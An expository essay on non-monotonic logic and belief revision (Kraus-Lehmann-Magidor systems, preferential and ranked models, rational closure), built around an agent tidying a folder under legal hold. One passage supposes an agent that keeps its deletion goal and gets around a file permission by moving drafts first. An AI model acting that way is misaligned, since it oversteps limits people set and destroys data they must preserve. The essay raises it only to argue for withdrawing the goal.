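# Non-monotonic inference and belief revision for AI agents with uncertain goals

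## What does it mean to withdraw a conclusion about a goal?

In non-monotonic inference, new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. Belief revision, a neighbouring field, studies how to take new information into a set of beliefs without ending up in contradiction. Philosophers have discussed tentative reasoning since Aristotle, and computer scientists began to build formal logics for it in the late 1970s because they wanted programs that could act on incomplete knowledge. The standard examples concern facts, such as whether a particular bird can fly, but the same problem arises when it is unclear what somebody wants. A software agent that acts for a person or an organisation, its principal, usually has to guess part of its task, and some guesses turn out wrong.

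The guessing is hard to avoid because instructions leave things out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and context together do not settle which sequence of actions the user wants. An agent given such a request can act on an assumption about the user's intent, ask, or hold off. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window. They passed on all of it only 34% of the time. A real principal often starts with only a rough idea of what she wants, so ordinary requests may well be complete even less often.

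### The tidying example

A principal asks her agent to tidy a project folder (t). The folder contains a current report and older drafts. In the past, she has used "tidy" to mean deleting old drafts, and she has liked to get a short note of what changed. So the agent concludes that she wants the old drafts deleted (d) and a summary of the changes (s). She said neither, but both conclusions are reasonable, and the agent plans to delete the drafts and then write the summary.

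Before deleting anything, the agent finds a notice that the folder is under legal hold (h), so the organisation must preserve the documents because they may be needed for a lawsuit or investigation. The agent should now drop d but keep s, since a duty to preserve documents is no reason to think that she has lost interest in what changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (February 2026), a safety document for a programming model, warns of a similar risk, since simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can hide operations that destroy data. Withdrawing d does not restore drafts that have already been deleted, so the agent has to withdraw d before acting on it.

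The agent's rule that tidying includes deleting old drafts is a *default*, a rule that holds normally but allows exceptions. Its conclusion d was a *defeasible conclusion*, one that it reasonably drew from the information it had and that further information may defeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such arguments as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid", so the agent made no mistake in concluding d at first. The agent withdraws d after learning h, but h does not refute the default. Tidying still normally includes deleting old drafts, just as most birds still fly after one learns that Tweety, a bird, is a penguin.

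Dropping d is a weaker step than concluding that she wants the drafts kept, since she may not know about the hold and may still want them deleted. The hold forbids deletion whatever she wants, and a file permission could enforce it. Withdrawing d still matters, because an agent that kept d as its goal would have a reason to get around the permission, for instance by first moving the drafts somewhere it does not apply.

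The philosopher John Pollock, whose work the same encyclopedia entry describes, distinguished two ways new information can defeat a conclusion. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support it in this case. If the principal herself arranged the hold, h rebuts d. If the agent instead learns that her message was about a different folder, that undercuts the inference to d and also removes s.

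### How the example breaks monotonicity

Ordinary mathematical proof is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when you add more. In symbols, if A ⊢ q and B contains everything in A, then B ⊢ q, where ⊢ means "proves". McCarthy explains why in *Circumscription*, a founding paper from 1980. A proof from A needs only the sentences in A and the axioms and rules of logic. All of these are still available when the premises are B, so the same proof works.

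If the agent instead reasons classically and treats its default as a strict rule, t → d, it derives d from t. When it learns h, the proof of d is still valid, so the agent keeps d. Adding a second rule, h → ¬d (¬ means "not"), makes things worse, because the agent then derives both d and ¬d, and in classical logic a contradiction proves everything, including that she wants the current report deleted.

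Writing the exception into the rule, as (t ∧ ¬h) → d with ∧ for "and", restores consistency, but the agent can no longer infer d from t alone. It must first prove that there is no hold. It must also prove that no colleague is working from an old draft, that no draft contains the only copy of some figure, and so on for every exception anyone can think of. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem and illustrates it with a rowboat. A strict statement of when a boat will get someone across a river must say that the oars and rowlocks are present and intact and that they fit each other, and somebody will always think of a further condition.

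So the agent needs a consequence relation on which d follows from t but not from t and h together. Giving up monotonicity makes that easy, but it is harder to explain why h removes d and leaves s alone. Some formal systems fail at this, a defect that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) discusses as the drowning problem. In these systems, because penguins are exceptional birds with respect to flight, one can no longer conclude that they have wings. An agent with the same defect would treat a folder under hold as exceptional in general and skip the summary. Some philosophers and psychologists have suggested that causal or explanatory links should decide how far an exception spreads. That fits the tidying case well enough, since a hold is meant to preserve documents and writing a summary destroys none, but someone has to supply the agent with knowledge of these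 links.

### Reading A |~ B

The notation for this kind of consequence is A |~ B, which means that from A, and nothing more, one normally concludes B. For Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, to assert it is to be willing, if A is true, to jump to the conclusion B, defeasibly. What the agent has learned about the case at hand goes on the left. Its defaults stay in the background, as do hard constraints (a deleted file is no longer in the folder). The tidying example then comes to this:

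- t |~ d and t |~ s
- t ∧ h |~ s
- but not t ∧ h |~ d

All of these hold at once, before and after the agent reads the notice. Reading it changes only which left-hand side describes the agent's situation. The agent withdraws d when it moves from t to t ∧ h and d is no longer among the consequences.

A |~ B is easily confused with the classical "if A then B", A → B, which only rules out that A is true and B false. From t → d one can infer (t ∧ h) → d, but |~ allows no such step. Confusing the two can also cause a less obvious error. The agent accepts t |~ d, and d logically implies h → d, because an if-then statement with a true second half is true. The agent should therefore also accept t |~ (h → d), meaning that given the request, normally, if there is a hold then she wants the drafts deleted. This is harmless as a by-product of expecting d, but it would be disastrous as a rule to apply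 on finding a hold. Kraus and colleagues make the same point with penguins. Because birds normally fly, one can accept that "if it is a penguin then it flies" is normally true of a bird, and still deny that penguins normally fly. The hold therefore has to go on the left of |~, as part of what the agent knows.

A |~ B also does not mean that B is probable given A. An agent that gives d a probability of 0.9 has to account for the 0.1 probability that d is false in every later step of its reasoning, whereas an agent that accepts d plans as if d were true until something defeats it. Acceptance could be defined by a threshold, so that A |~ B holds whenever the probability of B given A exceeds some number below 1, but Kraus and colleagues note that this breaks rules they want to keep. What is normal also need not be frequent. On one account of sentences like "Birds fly", that sentence could be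 true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird flightless.

McCarthy also complained that people settle on the normal reading of a story before they have thought of the odd possibilities to which they might assign a probability. This seems right as psychology, but it is less clear that it counts against probability as a standard for good reasoning, since people can always ask afterwards how likely the odd possibilities were.

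### Why accept conclusions at all?

An agent that never concluded anything beyond its literal instructions would have no conclusions to withdraw, but it could hardly plan. McCarthy illustrates this with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who suggests walking to a bridge upstream, since nobody said there was none. If bridges are ruled out, the solver suggests a helicopter, and when shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak. Planning a crossing requires assuming that there is no bridge and that the boat works, and every later step depends on those assumptions. Convention protects them in a puzzle, but McCarthy adds that someone at a real river would hold them only as a hypothesis. A program that has made a plan on such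 assumptions might carry it out immediately, or it might first look for facts that would change it. The agent with a folder to tidy is in the same position as someone at a real river, and searching for notices would take it very little time.

Defaults also save the principal from stating the obvious. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an agent that buys holidays. If the agent is told nothing about a beach, it concludes that a resort is away from one. If it then learns that the resort is on the beach, it drops that conclusion and infers that guests can swim. It withdraws the conclusion about swimming when it learns of an enclosed bay and a big city, and restores it when it also learns that the resort is in British Columbia. So a withdrawal can itself be defeasible. If the tidying agent learns that the hold ended last month, d may return.

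A principal could spell out only so much, at least for language models of 2024 and early 2025. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and varied which of them, and how many, each prompt stated. As the number grew, accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%. The models had to guess any requirements left out. They met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases, but this share was only 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather. Newer models probably do better on both counts, but the gap suggests that exceptions such as "keep the drafts if there is a legal hold" are harder to guess than the normal case.

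The agent could also ask about everything. That is safer, but it takes up the principal's time, and answering twenty questions about a folder could take her as long as tidying it herself. A sensible policy depends on the stakes. The philosopher John Horty, writing about conclusions that rest on conflicting arguments, would accept them when the value of drawing conclusions is high relative to the harm of being wrong, and avoid them as that harm increases. By the same standard, the agent can assume s freely, because an unwanted summary wastes a minute, but should be slow to act on d.

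### A short history

Programs drew defeasible conclusions before anyone had a theory of them. McCarthy's lecture note *Who did what in non-monotonic reasoning* (1984) traces this practice to the programming languages Micro-Planner and Prolog, in which a program could treat a statement as false because its attempt to prove it had failed. Three independent attempts at a theory followed in the second half of the 1970s. McCarthy's circumscription assumes that the only things with a given property (being abnormal, say) are those that the known facts force to have it. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, used rules of the form "if this is known, and nothing shows that to be false, infer the following". McDermott and Doyle (1978), in *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, added a possibility operator to ordinary logic, producing a system in which new axioms can invalidate old theorems. All three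 appeared in a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in April 1980, which researchers came to regard as the field's coming of age. Within months, Israel (1980) argued in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic* that the whole enterprise confused questions about proof with questions about what to believe.

Belief revision directly addressed the question of what to believe. In 1985 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in *On the logic of theory change*, studied how to remove a statement from a theory and how to revise a theory to include a new one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject from work on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from work on conditional sentences. In the same year the logician Dov Gabbay asked what minimal conditions a consequence relation must meet to count as a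 non-monotonic *logic*, and Yoav Shoham later proposed interpreting such relations by ordering possible worlds from more to less normal. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor combined these two approaches in 1990. They complained that researchers had almost always described non-monotonic reasoning by the one property it lacks. They studied the relation |~ itself and matched families of rules for it to families of models, which made it possible to compare circumscription, default logic and other systems by the rules each satisfies.

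## Which rules should tentative reasoning obey?

An agent can give up monotonicity and still reason absurdly. It could, for instance, conclude d from t and drop d on learning h, but also give up the summary as soon as the principal confirmed that she wanted the drafts deleted. Kraus and colleagues therefore asked which rules a tentative reasoner should obey. Each rule they settled on has the form "if certain conclusions belong to |~, then so does a further one." Their weakest system, C (for "cumulative"), has five such rules. They regarded these as the minimum for anything worth calling a logic, though they admitted that this view might only reflect how little they knew about weaker systems.

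### System C

Three of the five are hardly controversial, and every non-monotonic system that Kraus and colleagues knew of satisfied them.

- *Reflexivity*: A |~ A. Whatever stands on the left is also a conclusion. Given a request to tidy, the agent concludes that there is a request to tidy (t |~ t).
- *Left Logical Equivalence*: if A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C. From t ∧ h |~ s the agent gets h ∧ t |~ s, so the order in which it lists the request and the hold makes no difference.
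- *Right Weakening*: if A |~ B and B logically implies C, then A |~ C. From t |~ d the agent gets t |~ (d ∨ s), where ∨ means "or".

Right Weakening lets the agent weaken its conclusion about what the principal wants, but it doesn't weaken the wish itself. If d says that she wants the drafts deleted, it follows that she wants the drafts deleted or she wants the current report deleted, because the first half is true, but it doesn't follow that she would be content with either deletion.

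The fourth rule is *Cut*: if A |~ B and A ∧ B |~ C, then A |~ C. Suppose the agent concludes d from t, and also accepts that someone who asks for tidying and wants drafts deleted normally wants a summary (t ∧ d |~ s). Cut then lets it conclude s from t alone. Kraus and colleagues point out that this treats a plausible conclusion as just as secure as the premises behind it, so confidence does not fall along a chain of inferences. Not everyone accepts that. Kraus and colleagues report that Gabbay, who first proposed the rule for non-monotonic logic, later suggested a weaker one.

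The fifth is *Cautious Monotony*: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A ∧ B |~ C. The agent expects both d and s. If the principal adds that she would like a summary, she only confirms what the agent expected, so it should still expect d (t ∧ s |~ d). The rule doesn't require the agent to keep expecting d after learning h, because the agent never concluded h from t. If it had expected a hold as well as d, the rule would have required t ∧ h |~ d. So an agent that rejects t ∧ h |~ d cannot expect both d and a hold, which seems right, since an agent that expects a hold shouldn't be planning to delete anything.

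Together, Cut and Cautious Monotony guarantee that if A |~ B, then A and A ∧ B have exactly the same conclusions. Cut ensures that adding B to the premises produces no new conclusions, and Cautious Monotony ensures that it removes none. An agent that obeys both doesn't need to redo its reasoning when it learns something it expected, and it can safely reuse its conclusions as premises.

Other rules follow from these five. *And* is the one an agent needs most often: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A |~ B ∧ C. Without it the agent could expect d and expect s, and still have no right to a single plan that assumes both. In the tidying example the derivation runs as follows:

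1. t |~ d and t |~ s (given).
2. t ∧ d |~ s, by Cautious Monotony from line 1.
3. t ∧ d ∧ s |~ d ∧ s, by Reflexivity and Right Weakening, since the left side logically implies the right.
4. t ∧ d |~ d ∧ s, by Cut from lines 2 and 3.
5. t |~ d ∧ s, by Cut from line 4 and t |~ d.

The same steps work for any A, B and C and can be repeated, so an agent that draws a hundred defeasible conclusions from the same premises must also accept that all hundred are true together. This is a problem for reading |~ as high probability, because each conclusion can be highly probable while their conjunction is improbable.

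### Or and system P

System P (for "preferential") adds one rule, *Or*, to those of System C: if A |~ C and B |~ C, then A ∨ B |~ C. Suppose the principal's message is garbled, and the agent can tell only that she asked it to tidy the folder (t) or close the project (c). If she normally wants a summary (s) in both cases, the agent should expect that she wants one (t ∨ c |~ s) without finding out which job she meant.

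Kraus and colleagues themselves raise an objection to Or. Suppose A |~ B means "if A is all I know, it is sensible to suppose B". An agent told that the folder is under hold might conclude that a lawyer has looked at the project. If told that the folder is *not* under hold, it might conclude the same, since people seldom mention the absence of a hold unless someone has checked. But "the folder is under hold or it is not" is true of every folder, so it gives the agent no reason to conclude that a lawyer has looked, and Or fails on this reading.

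Their answer is that the example leaves out a premise. The agent's conclusion depends on its *knowing* whether there is a hold, not on the hold itself, so that knowledge should appear on the left. The Or rule then applies only to "the agent knows that there is a hold, or knows that there is none", and from that the agent may well infer that a lawyer has been involved. I think this is a good answer, but it makes more work for whoever describes the agent's situation. How the agent learned something may matter as much as what it learned, and then both have to go on the left.

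The Or rule also lets the agent reason under a supposition. If t ∧ h |~ s, then t |~ (h → s), so the agent can work out in advance what it would conclude if there were a hold, and keep the result as an if-then statement. To derive this, we split t into two cases. In the first, t ∧ h |~ (h → s) by Right Weakening. In the second, t ∧ ¬h logically implies h → s, because h is false. The Or rule then combines the two cases, whose disjunction is equivalent to t.

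### Why Monotony, Transitivity and Contraposition are missing

Ordinary logic has three more rules that seem just as natural, and each would restore d after the agent had read the notice.

*Monotony* is the rule that if A logically implies B and B |~ C, then A |~ C. Since t ∧ h logically implies t, under this rule t |~ d directly gives t ∧ h |~ d.

*Transitivity*, the rule that if A |~ B and B |~ C, then A |~ C, is harder to resist. A request to tidy a folder under hold is still a request to tidy, so t ∧ h |~ t. Since t |~ d, Transitivity gives t ∧ h |~ d. The same argument works whenever one statement logically implies another, so adding Transitivity to system C also adds all of Monotony. Conversely, Monotony gives Transitivity, because it turns B |~ C into A ∧ B |~ C, and Cut with A |~ B then gives A |~ C. Cut looks like Transitivity, but it keeps the original premises on the left at every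 step. To reach d by Cut, the agent would need t ∧ h ∧ t |~ d, which it denies.

*Contraposition* allows one to pass from A |~ B to ¬B |~ ¬A. Here the route back to d takes a few lines:

1. t |~ d (given).
2. ¬d |~ ¬t, by Contraposition.
3. ¬d |~ ¬(t ∧ h), by Right Weakening, since ¬t implies ¬(t ∧ h).
4. t ∧ h |~ d, by Contraposition again, after cancelling the double negations.

Line 3 is quite plausible. When the principal does not want drafts deleted, she usually has not just asked for a folder under hold to be tidied, because such requests are rare. But line 4 is about what to expect when she does make such a request, and we can't infer that from how rare the requests are.

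The step from t |~ (h → d) to t ∧ h |~ d, which would lead an agent to delete drafts *because* it had found a hold, also belongs with these rules. Kraus and colleagues prove that in system C it is equivalent to Monotony and to Transitivity. Adding any of these rules to system P produces classical reasoning, in which the agent can derive A |~ B from its defaults exactly when A → B follows by ordinary logic from the same defaults read as strict rules.

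### Preferential models

Derivations show what follows from a list of defaults, but showing that something does not follow requires a model. A *preferential model* consists of a set of states, a world attached to each state, and an order ≺ on the states. A world specifies which statements are true, and x ≺ y means that state x is more normal than state y. No state is more normal than itself, and if x ≺ y and y ≺ z then x ≺ z, but two states need not be comparable. A state is *minimal* for A if A is true in it and in no state more normal than it. A |~ B holds in the model if B is true in every state that is minimal for A, that is, in all the most normal states where A is true.

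The order must also be *smooth*, meaning that if A is true in a state, either that state or some more normal one is minimal for A. Every finite model is smooth. An infinite one may not be, because A can be true in an endless series of ever more normal states. Then no state is minimal for A, so every B holds vacuously in all of A's minimal states, and A |~ B for any B, including contradictions. Cautious Monotony also fails. If B is true at just one point in the series, A ∧ B has a minimal state, and most of the conclusions that followed from A only because it had no minimal states don't follow from A ∧ B.

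Here is a small model of the tidying example. The request t is true in all eight states, and each state has a different combination of h, d and s. Each state is more normal than every state in a lower row, and states in the same row are not comparable.

| Normality | States |
|---|---|
| Most normal | (¬h, d, s) |
| Less normal | (¬h, ¬d, s), (¬h, d, ¬s), (h, d, s), (h, ¬d, s) |
| Least normal | (¬h, ¬d, ¬s), (h, d, ¬s), (h, ¬d, ¬s) |

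Given t alone, the only minimal state is the one in the top row, so the agent concludes that the principal wants the drafts deleted (t |~ d), that she wants a summary (t |~ s), and that there is no hold (t |~ ¬h). Once it reads the notice, it has to ignore the states without a hold, and the most normal remaining states are (h, d, s) and (h, ¬d, s). Both contain s, so t ∧ h |~ s. They differ on d, so the agent concludes neither d nor ¬d, which is right if the principal may not know about the hold. If she had instead said that she wanted no summary, the most normal remaining state would be (¬h, d, ¬s), and the agent would still expect her to want the drafts deleted.

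A relation |~ satisfies the rules of system P if and only if some preferential model defines it (the *representation theorem* for P).

One direction is proved by checking each rule. For Cautious Monotony, suppose A |~ B and A |~ C hold in a model, and let x be a minimal state for A ∧ B. If x were not minimal for A, then by smoothness there would be a more normal state that was. B would be true in that state because A |~ B, so x would not be minimal for A ∧ B, which is a contradiction. Hence x is minimal for A, and C is true in it. The rule Or is easier to check. A state that is minimal for A ∨ B makes A or B true, and it is minimal for whichever one it makes true. This depends on each state having a single world. A state that stood for everything the agent considers possible could make A ∨ B true without making either A or B true, which is how Or failed in the example about lawyers. Kraus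 and colleagues use these looser models for system C.

The proof of the other direction starts with any relation that obeys P and builds a model for it. Call a world *normal for A* if everything one concludes from A is true in it. Then A |~ B exactly when B is true in all the worlds normal for A. If B is true in all of them, then the conclusions drawn from A logically imply B, and finitely many of those conclusions are enough (the proof assumes a property called compactness, which ordinary propositional logic has). The And rule combines these into a single conclusion, and Right Weakening then gives A |~ B.

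Each state of the model pairs a world with a statement for which that world is normal. To order the states, Kraus and colleagues count A as at least as ordinary as B if A ∨ B |~ A, meaning that someone who learns only that A or B is true will conclude A. A state (m, A) is more normal than (n, B) if A is at least as ordinary as B and B is false in m. Most of the proof goes into showing that this order is transitive and smooth. The worlds in the minimal states for A are exactly the worlds normal for A, so the model reproduces the original inference relation.

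The definition uses states as well as worlds because, in this construction, a world that is normal for two statements appears in two states. Moinard's *Linking Makinson and Kraus-Lehmann-Magidor preferential entailments* shows that ordering sets of worlds removes the need for these duplicates, but ordering single worlds does not always do so.

The theorem implies that a conclusion is derivable from a list of defaults in P exactly when it holds in every preferential model of those defaults, so a single such model in which it fails shows that it is not derivable. The model above satisfies t |~ d and t |~ s but not t ∧ h |~ d, so deletion under a hold cannot be derived in P from those two defaults.

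Unfortunately, the same method shows how weak P is. If the state (h, ¬d, ¬s) is moved up one row, both defaults still hold but t ∧ h |~ s fails, so P does not justify keeping the summary either. It also does not justify keeping d after the agent learns that today is Tuesday. Kraus and colleagues thought that conclusions should survive irrelevant information of this sort, and they counted rational monotony among the desirable properties that many relations satisfying P lack.

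P does better when the agent has a default for the special case. Suppose the principal has told it that drafts under hold should stay, so that t ∧ h |~ ¬d. This is consistent with t |~ d, and nobody has to rank the two defaults by hand. The agent can also derive that a request to tidy normally comes without a hold. Reasoning under a supposition gives t |~ (h → ¬d), the And rule combines this with t |~ d, and Right Weakening then yields t |~ ¬h.

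### What happens when an agent stores its conclusions?

System C is of practical interest because some sensible methods of default reasoning, such as Reiter's default logic, do not obey it. In that logic, each default relies on an assumption. The agent applies defaults until no more apply, and its resulting beliefs must not contradict any assumption it has relied on. This set of beliefs is called an *extension*. Applying the defaults in a different order can produce a different extension, and a sceptical agent accepts only the beliefs that all extensions share.

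David Makinson found that sceptical default logic can violate Cautious Monotony. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, works through his counterexample, which needs only two defaults. Adapted to the folder, with a for "she wants the drafts archived", they could be these:

- Given a request to tidy, conclude d, unless something contradicts d.
- Given that she wants the drafts deleted or archived (d ∨ a), conclude ¬d, unless something contradicts ¬d.

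The second default is a sensible precaution for a principal who mentions both options. At first the agent knows only t, so the second default can't apply, and the agent uses the first to conclude d. This entails d ∨ a, but d now blocks the second default. The only extension contains both d and d ∨ a.

Now suppose the agent writes "drafts to be deleted or archived" in its notes and later reads this back as a fact. The second default can now apply first. It yields ¬d, which blocks the first default and, together with the note, implies a. There are two extensions, one with d and one with ¬d, so a sceptical agent no longer concludes d, even though it has learned nothing new from the principal.

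In this case the accident makes the agent more careful, but this isn't guaranteed. If we swap deletion and archiving in both defaults, the agent correctly plans to archive the drafts at first, but its own note creates an extension in which she wants them deleted. A bold agent, which accepts whatever appears in at least one extension, would then gain a conclusion it could not reach before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses Makinson's example to show that the bold policy violates Cut.

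*Axiomatic Aspects of Default Inference* identifies the general cause of the failure: an added conclusion can trigger a default that did not apply before, and this default can then block an earlier one. For defaults like the two above, which assume only what they conclude, Cautious Monotony does hold if there is never more than one extension. A designer could try to ensure this, but it is a strong condition for an agent that picks up its defaults piecemeal.

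Another option is to change the logic. Gerhard Brewka designed a version of default logic that satisfies cumulativity, and Aldo Antonelli redefined extensions so that Cut and Cautious Monotony both hold. Antoniou doubts that Brewka's version is worth its extra complexity and prefers Torsten Schaub's remedy of storing the conclusion as a new default together with the assumptions behind it. The note would then read "drafts to be deleted or archived, assuming that nothing contradicts d". If the agent then used the second default to conclude ¬d, it would contradict the assumption in the note, so the result would not count as an extension and only the original extension would remain. This seems to me the better habit for an agent in any case, because a note that records its assumption lapses when later evidence contradicts that assumption, whereas a bare fact stays in the file and looks just like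 something the principal said.

### Keeping Contraposition instead

The proof that Contraposition restores Monotony also uses Right Weakening, so one could keep Contraposition and reject Right Weakening instead. *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition* (Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona, 2024) takes this approach, with Contraposition as a basic rule. In its minimal logic, Right Weakening and Monotony are equivalent, so a non-monotonic logic that includes Contraposition cannot also include Right Weakening.

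Crupi and colleagues defend Contraposition by arguing that a good argument makes its premise incompatible, in some sense, with the denial of its conclusion. Incompatibility is symmetric, they argue, whether or not the argument is conclusive. For example, "Sophie is French, so she can read French" is a defeasible argument, but if it is good, so is "Sophie cannot read French, so she is not French". They also find the usual counterexamples weak. Opponents of Contraposition say that "birds typically fly" does not commit anyone to "non-flying things are typically non-birds", but Crupi and colleagues reply that the second sentence is true on a plausible reading.

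Against Right Weakening, they argue that A can be a reason for B without being a reason for B ∨ C, because the weaker conclusion may have less to do with A, or nothing at all. They trace the disagreement to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap. Hempel held that evidence for a statement is also evidence for whatever the statement implies. Carnap distinguished how firmly the evidence supports a statement from how much it *increases* that support. Hempel's principle fails under the second notion.

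Adding the rule that whatever follows logically also follows defeasibly means giving up Cut as well. Suppose A |~ B. Since A ∧ B logically implies B ∨ C, the new rule gives A ∧ B |~ (B ∨ C), and Cut then gives A |~ (B ∨ C). This restores Right Weakening, which together with Contraposition brings back Monotony.

Given Carnap's distinction, the two camps may be describing different things. If |~ picks out the reasons *for* a conclusion, the case against Right Weakening is fairly strong. But losing the rule would be a problem for an agent that has to decide what its task is, because it needs to know what to accept. If it had concluded d ∧ s, it could not in general go on to conclude s, so it might accept a plan as a whole without being entitled to accept its parts. Crupi and colleagues describe their minimal logic as far too simple for a full account of defeasible reasoning, and they leave open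 how many of the weaker monotony rules one can add to it without restoring full Monotony. An earlier, related conditional from Crupi and Iacona satisfies Contraposition, Cautious Monotony and And, but not Rational Monotony.

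## What does rational monotony require?

System P allows the agent to give up d when it learns that today is Tuesday, but *rational monotony* does not. Under this rule, if A |~ C, and A |~ ¬B does not hold, then A ∧ B |~ C. Let w stand for "today is Tuesday". The agent has t |~ d and has drawn no conclusion about the day of the week, so t |~ ¬w does not hold, and the rule gives t ∧ w |~ d.

Cautious monotony guarantees only that an agent keeps a conclusion when it learns something it already expected. Rational monotony extends this guarantee to anything the agent did not expect to be false. Equivalently, if A |~ C holds and A ∧ B |~ C does not, then A |~ ¬B. So an agent that would drop the conclusion d on finding a hold must already conclude, from the request alone, that there is no hold.

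### The case for the rule

Lehmann and Magidor give the main defence in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992). They argue that when nothing suggests that a new fact makes a difference, it is sensible to assume that it makes none. Some normal requests to tidy presumably arrive on Tuesdays, so the agent should expect of those whatever it expects of requests to tidy in general. An agent limited to P would need a separate default for each day of the week, and for every other fact it might come across. With rational monotony, it has to reconsider its conclusions only when something surprises it. Ken Satoh called such reasoning "lazy", a name Lehmann and Magidor thought apt.

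Another argument for rational monotony comes from a weaker rule called Negation Rationality. Suppose the agent expects d given t, but would drop d if it learned either that a colleague had opened the folder today (o) or that no colleague had. One of the two must be true, so the agent is relying on a conclusion that it would abandon as soon as it checked, whatever it found. System P permits this, but rational monotony rules it out. If t ∧ o |~ d fails, rational monotony gives t |~ ¬o, and Cautious Monotony then gives t ∧ ¬o |~ d.

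Rational monotony conflicts with some instructions that contain the word "unless". Suppose a designer writes "given a request to tidy, conclude d unless there is evidence of a hold", and intends the agent to have no opinion about holds until it finds one. Then t |~ d holds, but t ∧ h |~ d and t |~ ¬h both fail, which rational monotony forbids. Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, concludes that "unless" rules of this kind, which are standard in logic programming, cannot be reconciled with it. Requiring the agent to conclude that there is no hold seems fair when a hold is the only possible obstacle, since an agent about to delete files is in effect betting that there is none. The commitment is heavier with fifty possible obstacles, because by the And rule the agent must then conclude that none of the fifty is present.

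Pollock and other philosophers of conditional sentences have also objected to a closely related principle. Lehmann and Magidor reply that these objections do not apply to |~, though they recommend that readers consider them.

### Ranked models

In a preferential model, two states need not be comparable. Lehmann and Magidor report an example by David Makinson that shows how this lets rational monotony fail. Adapted to the folder, the example has three states: the principal wants the drafts archived, deleted, or left alone. Archiving is more normal than deleting, and leaving them alone is not comparable with either. The minimal states are "archived" and "left alone", so the agent concludes that she does not want the drafts deleted, but it does not conclude that she wants them archived.

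Now she says that she does not want them archived. This does not contradict anything the agent had concluded. But "archived" was the only state more normal than "deleted", so ruling it out makes "deleted" minimal, and the agent can no longer conclude that she does not want them deleted.

A *ranked model* prevents this by sorting all the states into levels. Formally, it is a preferential model with a function r that assigns each state a place in a total order, such that x ≺ y exactly when r(x) < r(y). "Left alone" must now go on one of these levels. If it is as normal as "archived" or more normal, it is also more normal than "deleted", and the agent keeps its conclusion when archiving is ruled out. If it is less normal than "archived", the agent would have expected archiving from the start, and the principal's message would have been a surprise.

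By Lehmann and Magidor's representation theorem, a relation |~ satisfies the rules of P together with rational monotony if and only if some ranked model defines it. They call such relations *rational*. To see why ranked models obey rational monotony, suppose A |~ C holds and A |~ ¬B does not. Then B is true in some minimal state for A, meaning a state where A is true on the lowest level that has one. That level is also the lowest with a state where A ∧ B is true, so every minimal state for A ∧ B is also minimal for A, and C is true in it.

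The proof of the converse builds the levels from the inference relation itself. A counts as no more exceptional than B unless A ∨ B |~ ¬A, and rational monotony makes this comparison transitive. Similar levels of plausibility appear in AGM revision, the standard theory of belief change.

### Why the rule does not pick an answer

The three-row model of the tidying example is ranked, and in it the agent keeps s after learning h. Moving the state (h, ¬d, ¬s) up one row gives another ranked model, in which the agent loses s. Both inference relations are rational because the agent had concluded in each case that there was no hold, and rational monotony doesn't require an agent to keep its other conclusions after learning something that contradicts one of them.

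Let t mean that someone asks for tidying and w that it is Tuesday. Given t |~ d, a rational relation must contain either t ∧ w |~ d or t |~ ¬w, but as Lehmann points out, the rule doesn't determine which. One agent might treat the day as irrelevant. Another might conclude, absurdly, that people normally don't ask for tidying on Tuesdays, and not know what to expect if someone does.

Accepting only the inferences shared by all rational relations that contain the listed defaults preserves the rules of P but can violate rational monotony. The rules of P are preserved because if every relation contains a rule's premises, every relation also contains its conclusion. Rational monotony, however, also has a condition that a particular inference is absent. The two agents just described both accept t |~ d, but the first rejects t |~ ¬w and the second rejects t ∧ w |~ d, so they share neither of these.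 Given t |~ d and the absence of t |~ ¬w, rational monotony requires t ∧ w |~ d, so the inferences they share violate it.

This approach gains nothing, because Lehmann and Magidor prove that what all the rational relations containing a list have in common is exactly what P derives from the list. Suppose P does not derive A |~ B. They show that one can then add A |~ ¬B to the list and extend the result to a rational relation in which A is still possible. That relation cannot also contain A |~ B, because A would then lead to a contradiction. So A |~ B is not common to all the rational relations containing the list.

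We therefore have to choose among the rational relations. Lehmann and Magidor describe the choice as an argument between two people who accept the same defaults but support different relations. Either person can attack the other's relation for containing a conclusion that their own lacks. The other can answer by pointing to a conclusion that only the attacker's relation contains and that concerns a more usual situation. A relation is preferable if its supporter can answer every attack and can make at least one attack that the other cannot answer. The *rational closure* of a list of defaults is the rational relation preferable to all others that contain the list. Every finite list has one, but some infinite lists do not.

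### Computing rational closure

A simple algorithm for finite lists of defaults temporarily treats each default A |~ B as the strict statement A → B. A statement is *exceptional* for a list if the strict versions of the list's defaults together imply that the statement is false.

1. Start with the whole list, E₀.
2. Find the defaults in E₀ whose left sides are exceptional for E₀. These form the list E₁.
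3. Do the same with E₁ to obtain E₂, and continue until the list stops shrinking.
4. The *rank* of a statement is the number of the first list for which it is not exceptional. A statement that is exceptional for all of them has no rank.
5. Accept A |~ B if the rank of A is lower than the rank of A ∧ ¬B, or if A ∧ ¬B has no rank.

Stranger situations have higher ranks, so the last step accepts B when "A and not B" is stranger than A alone.

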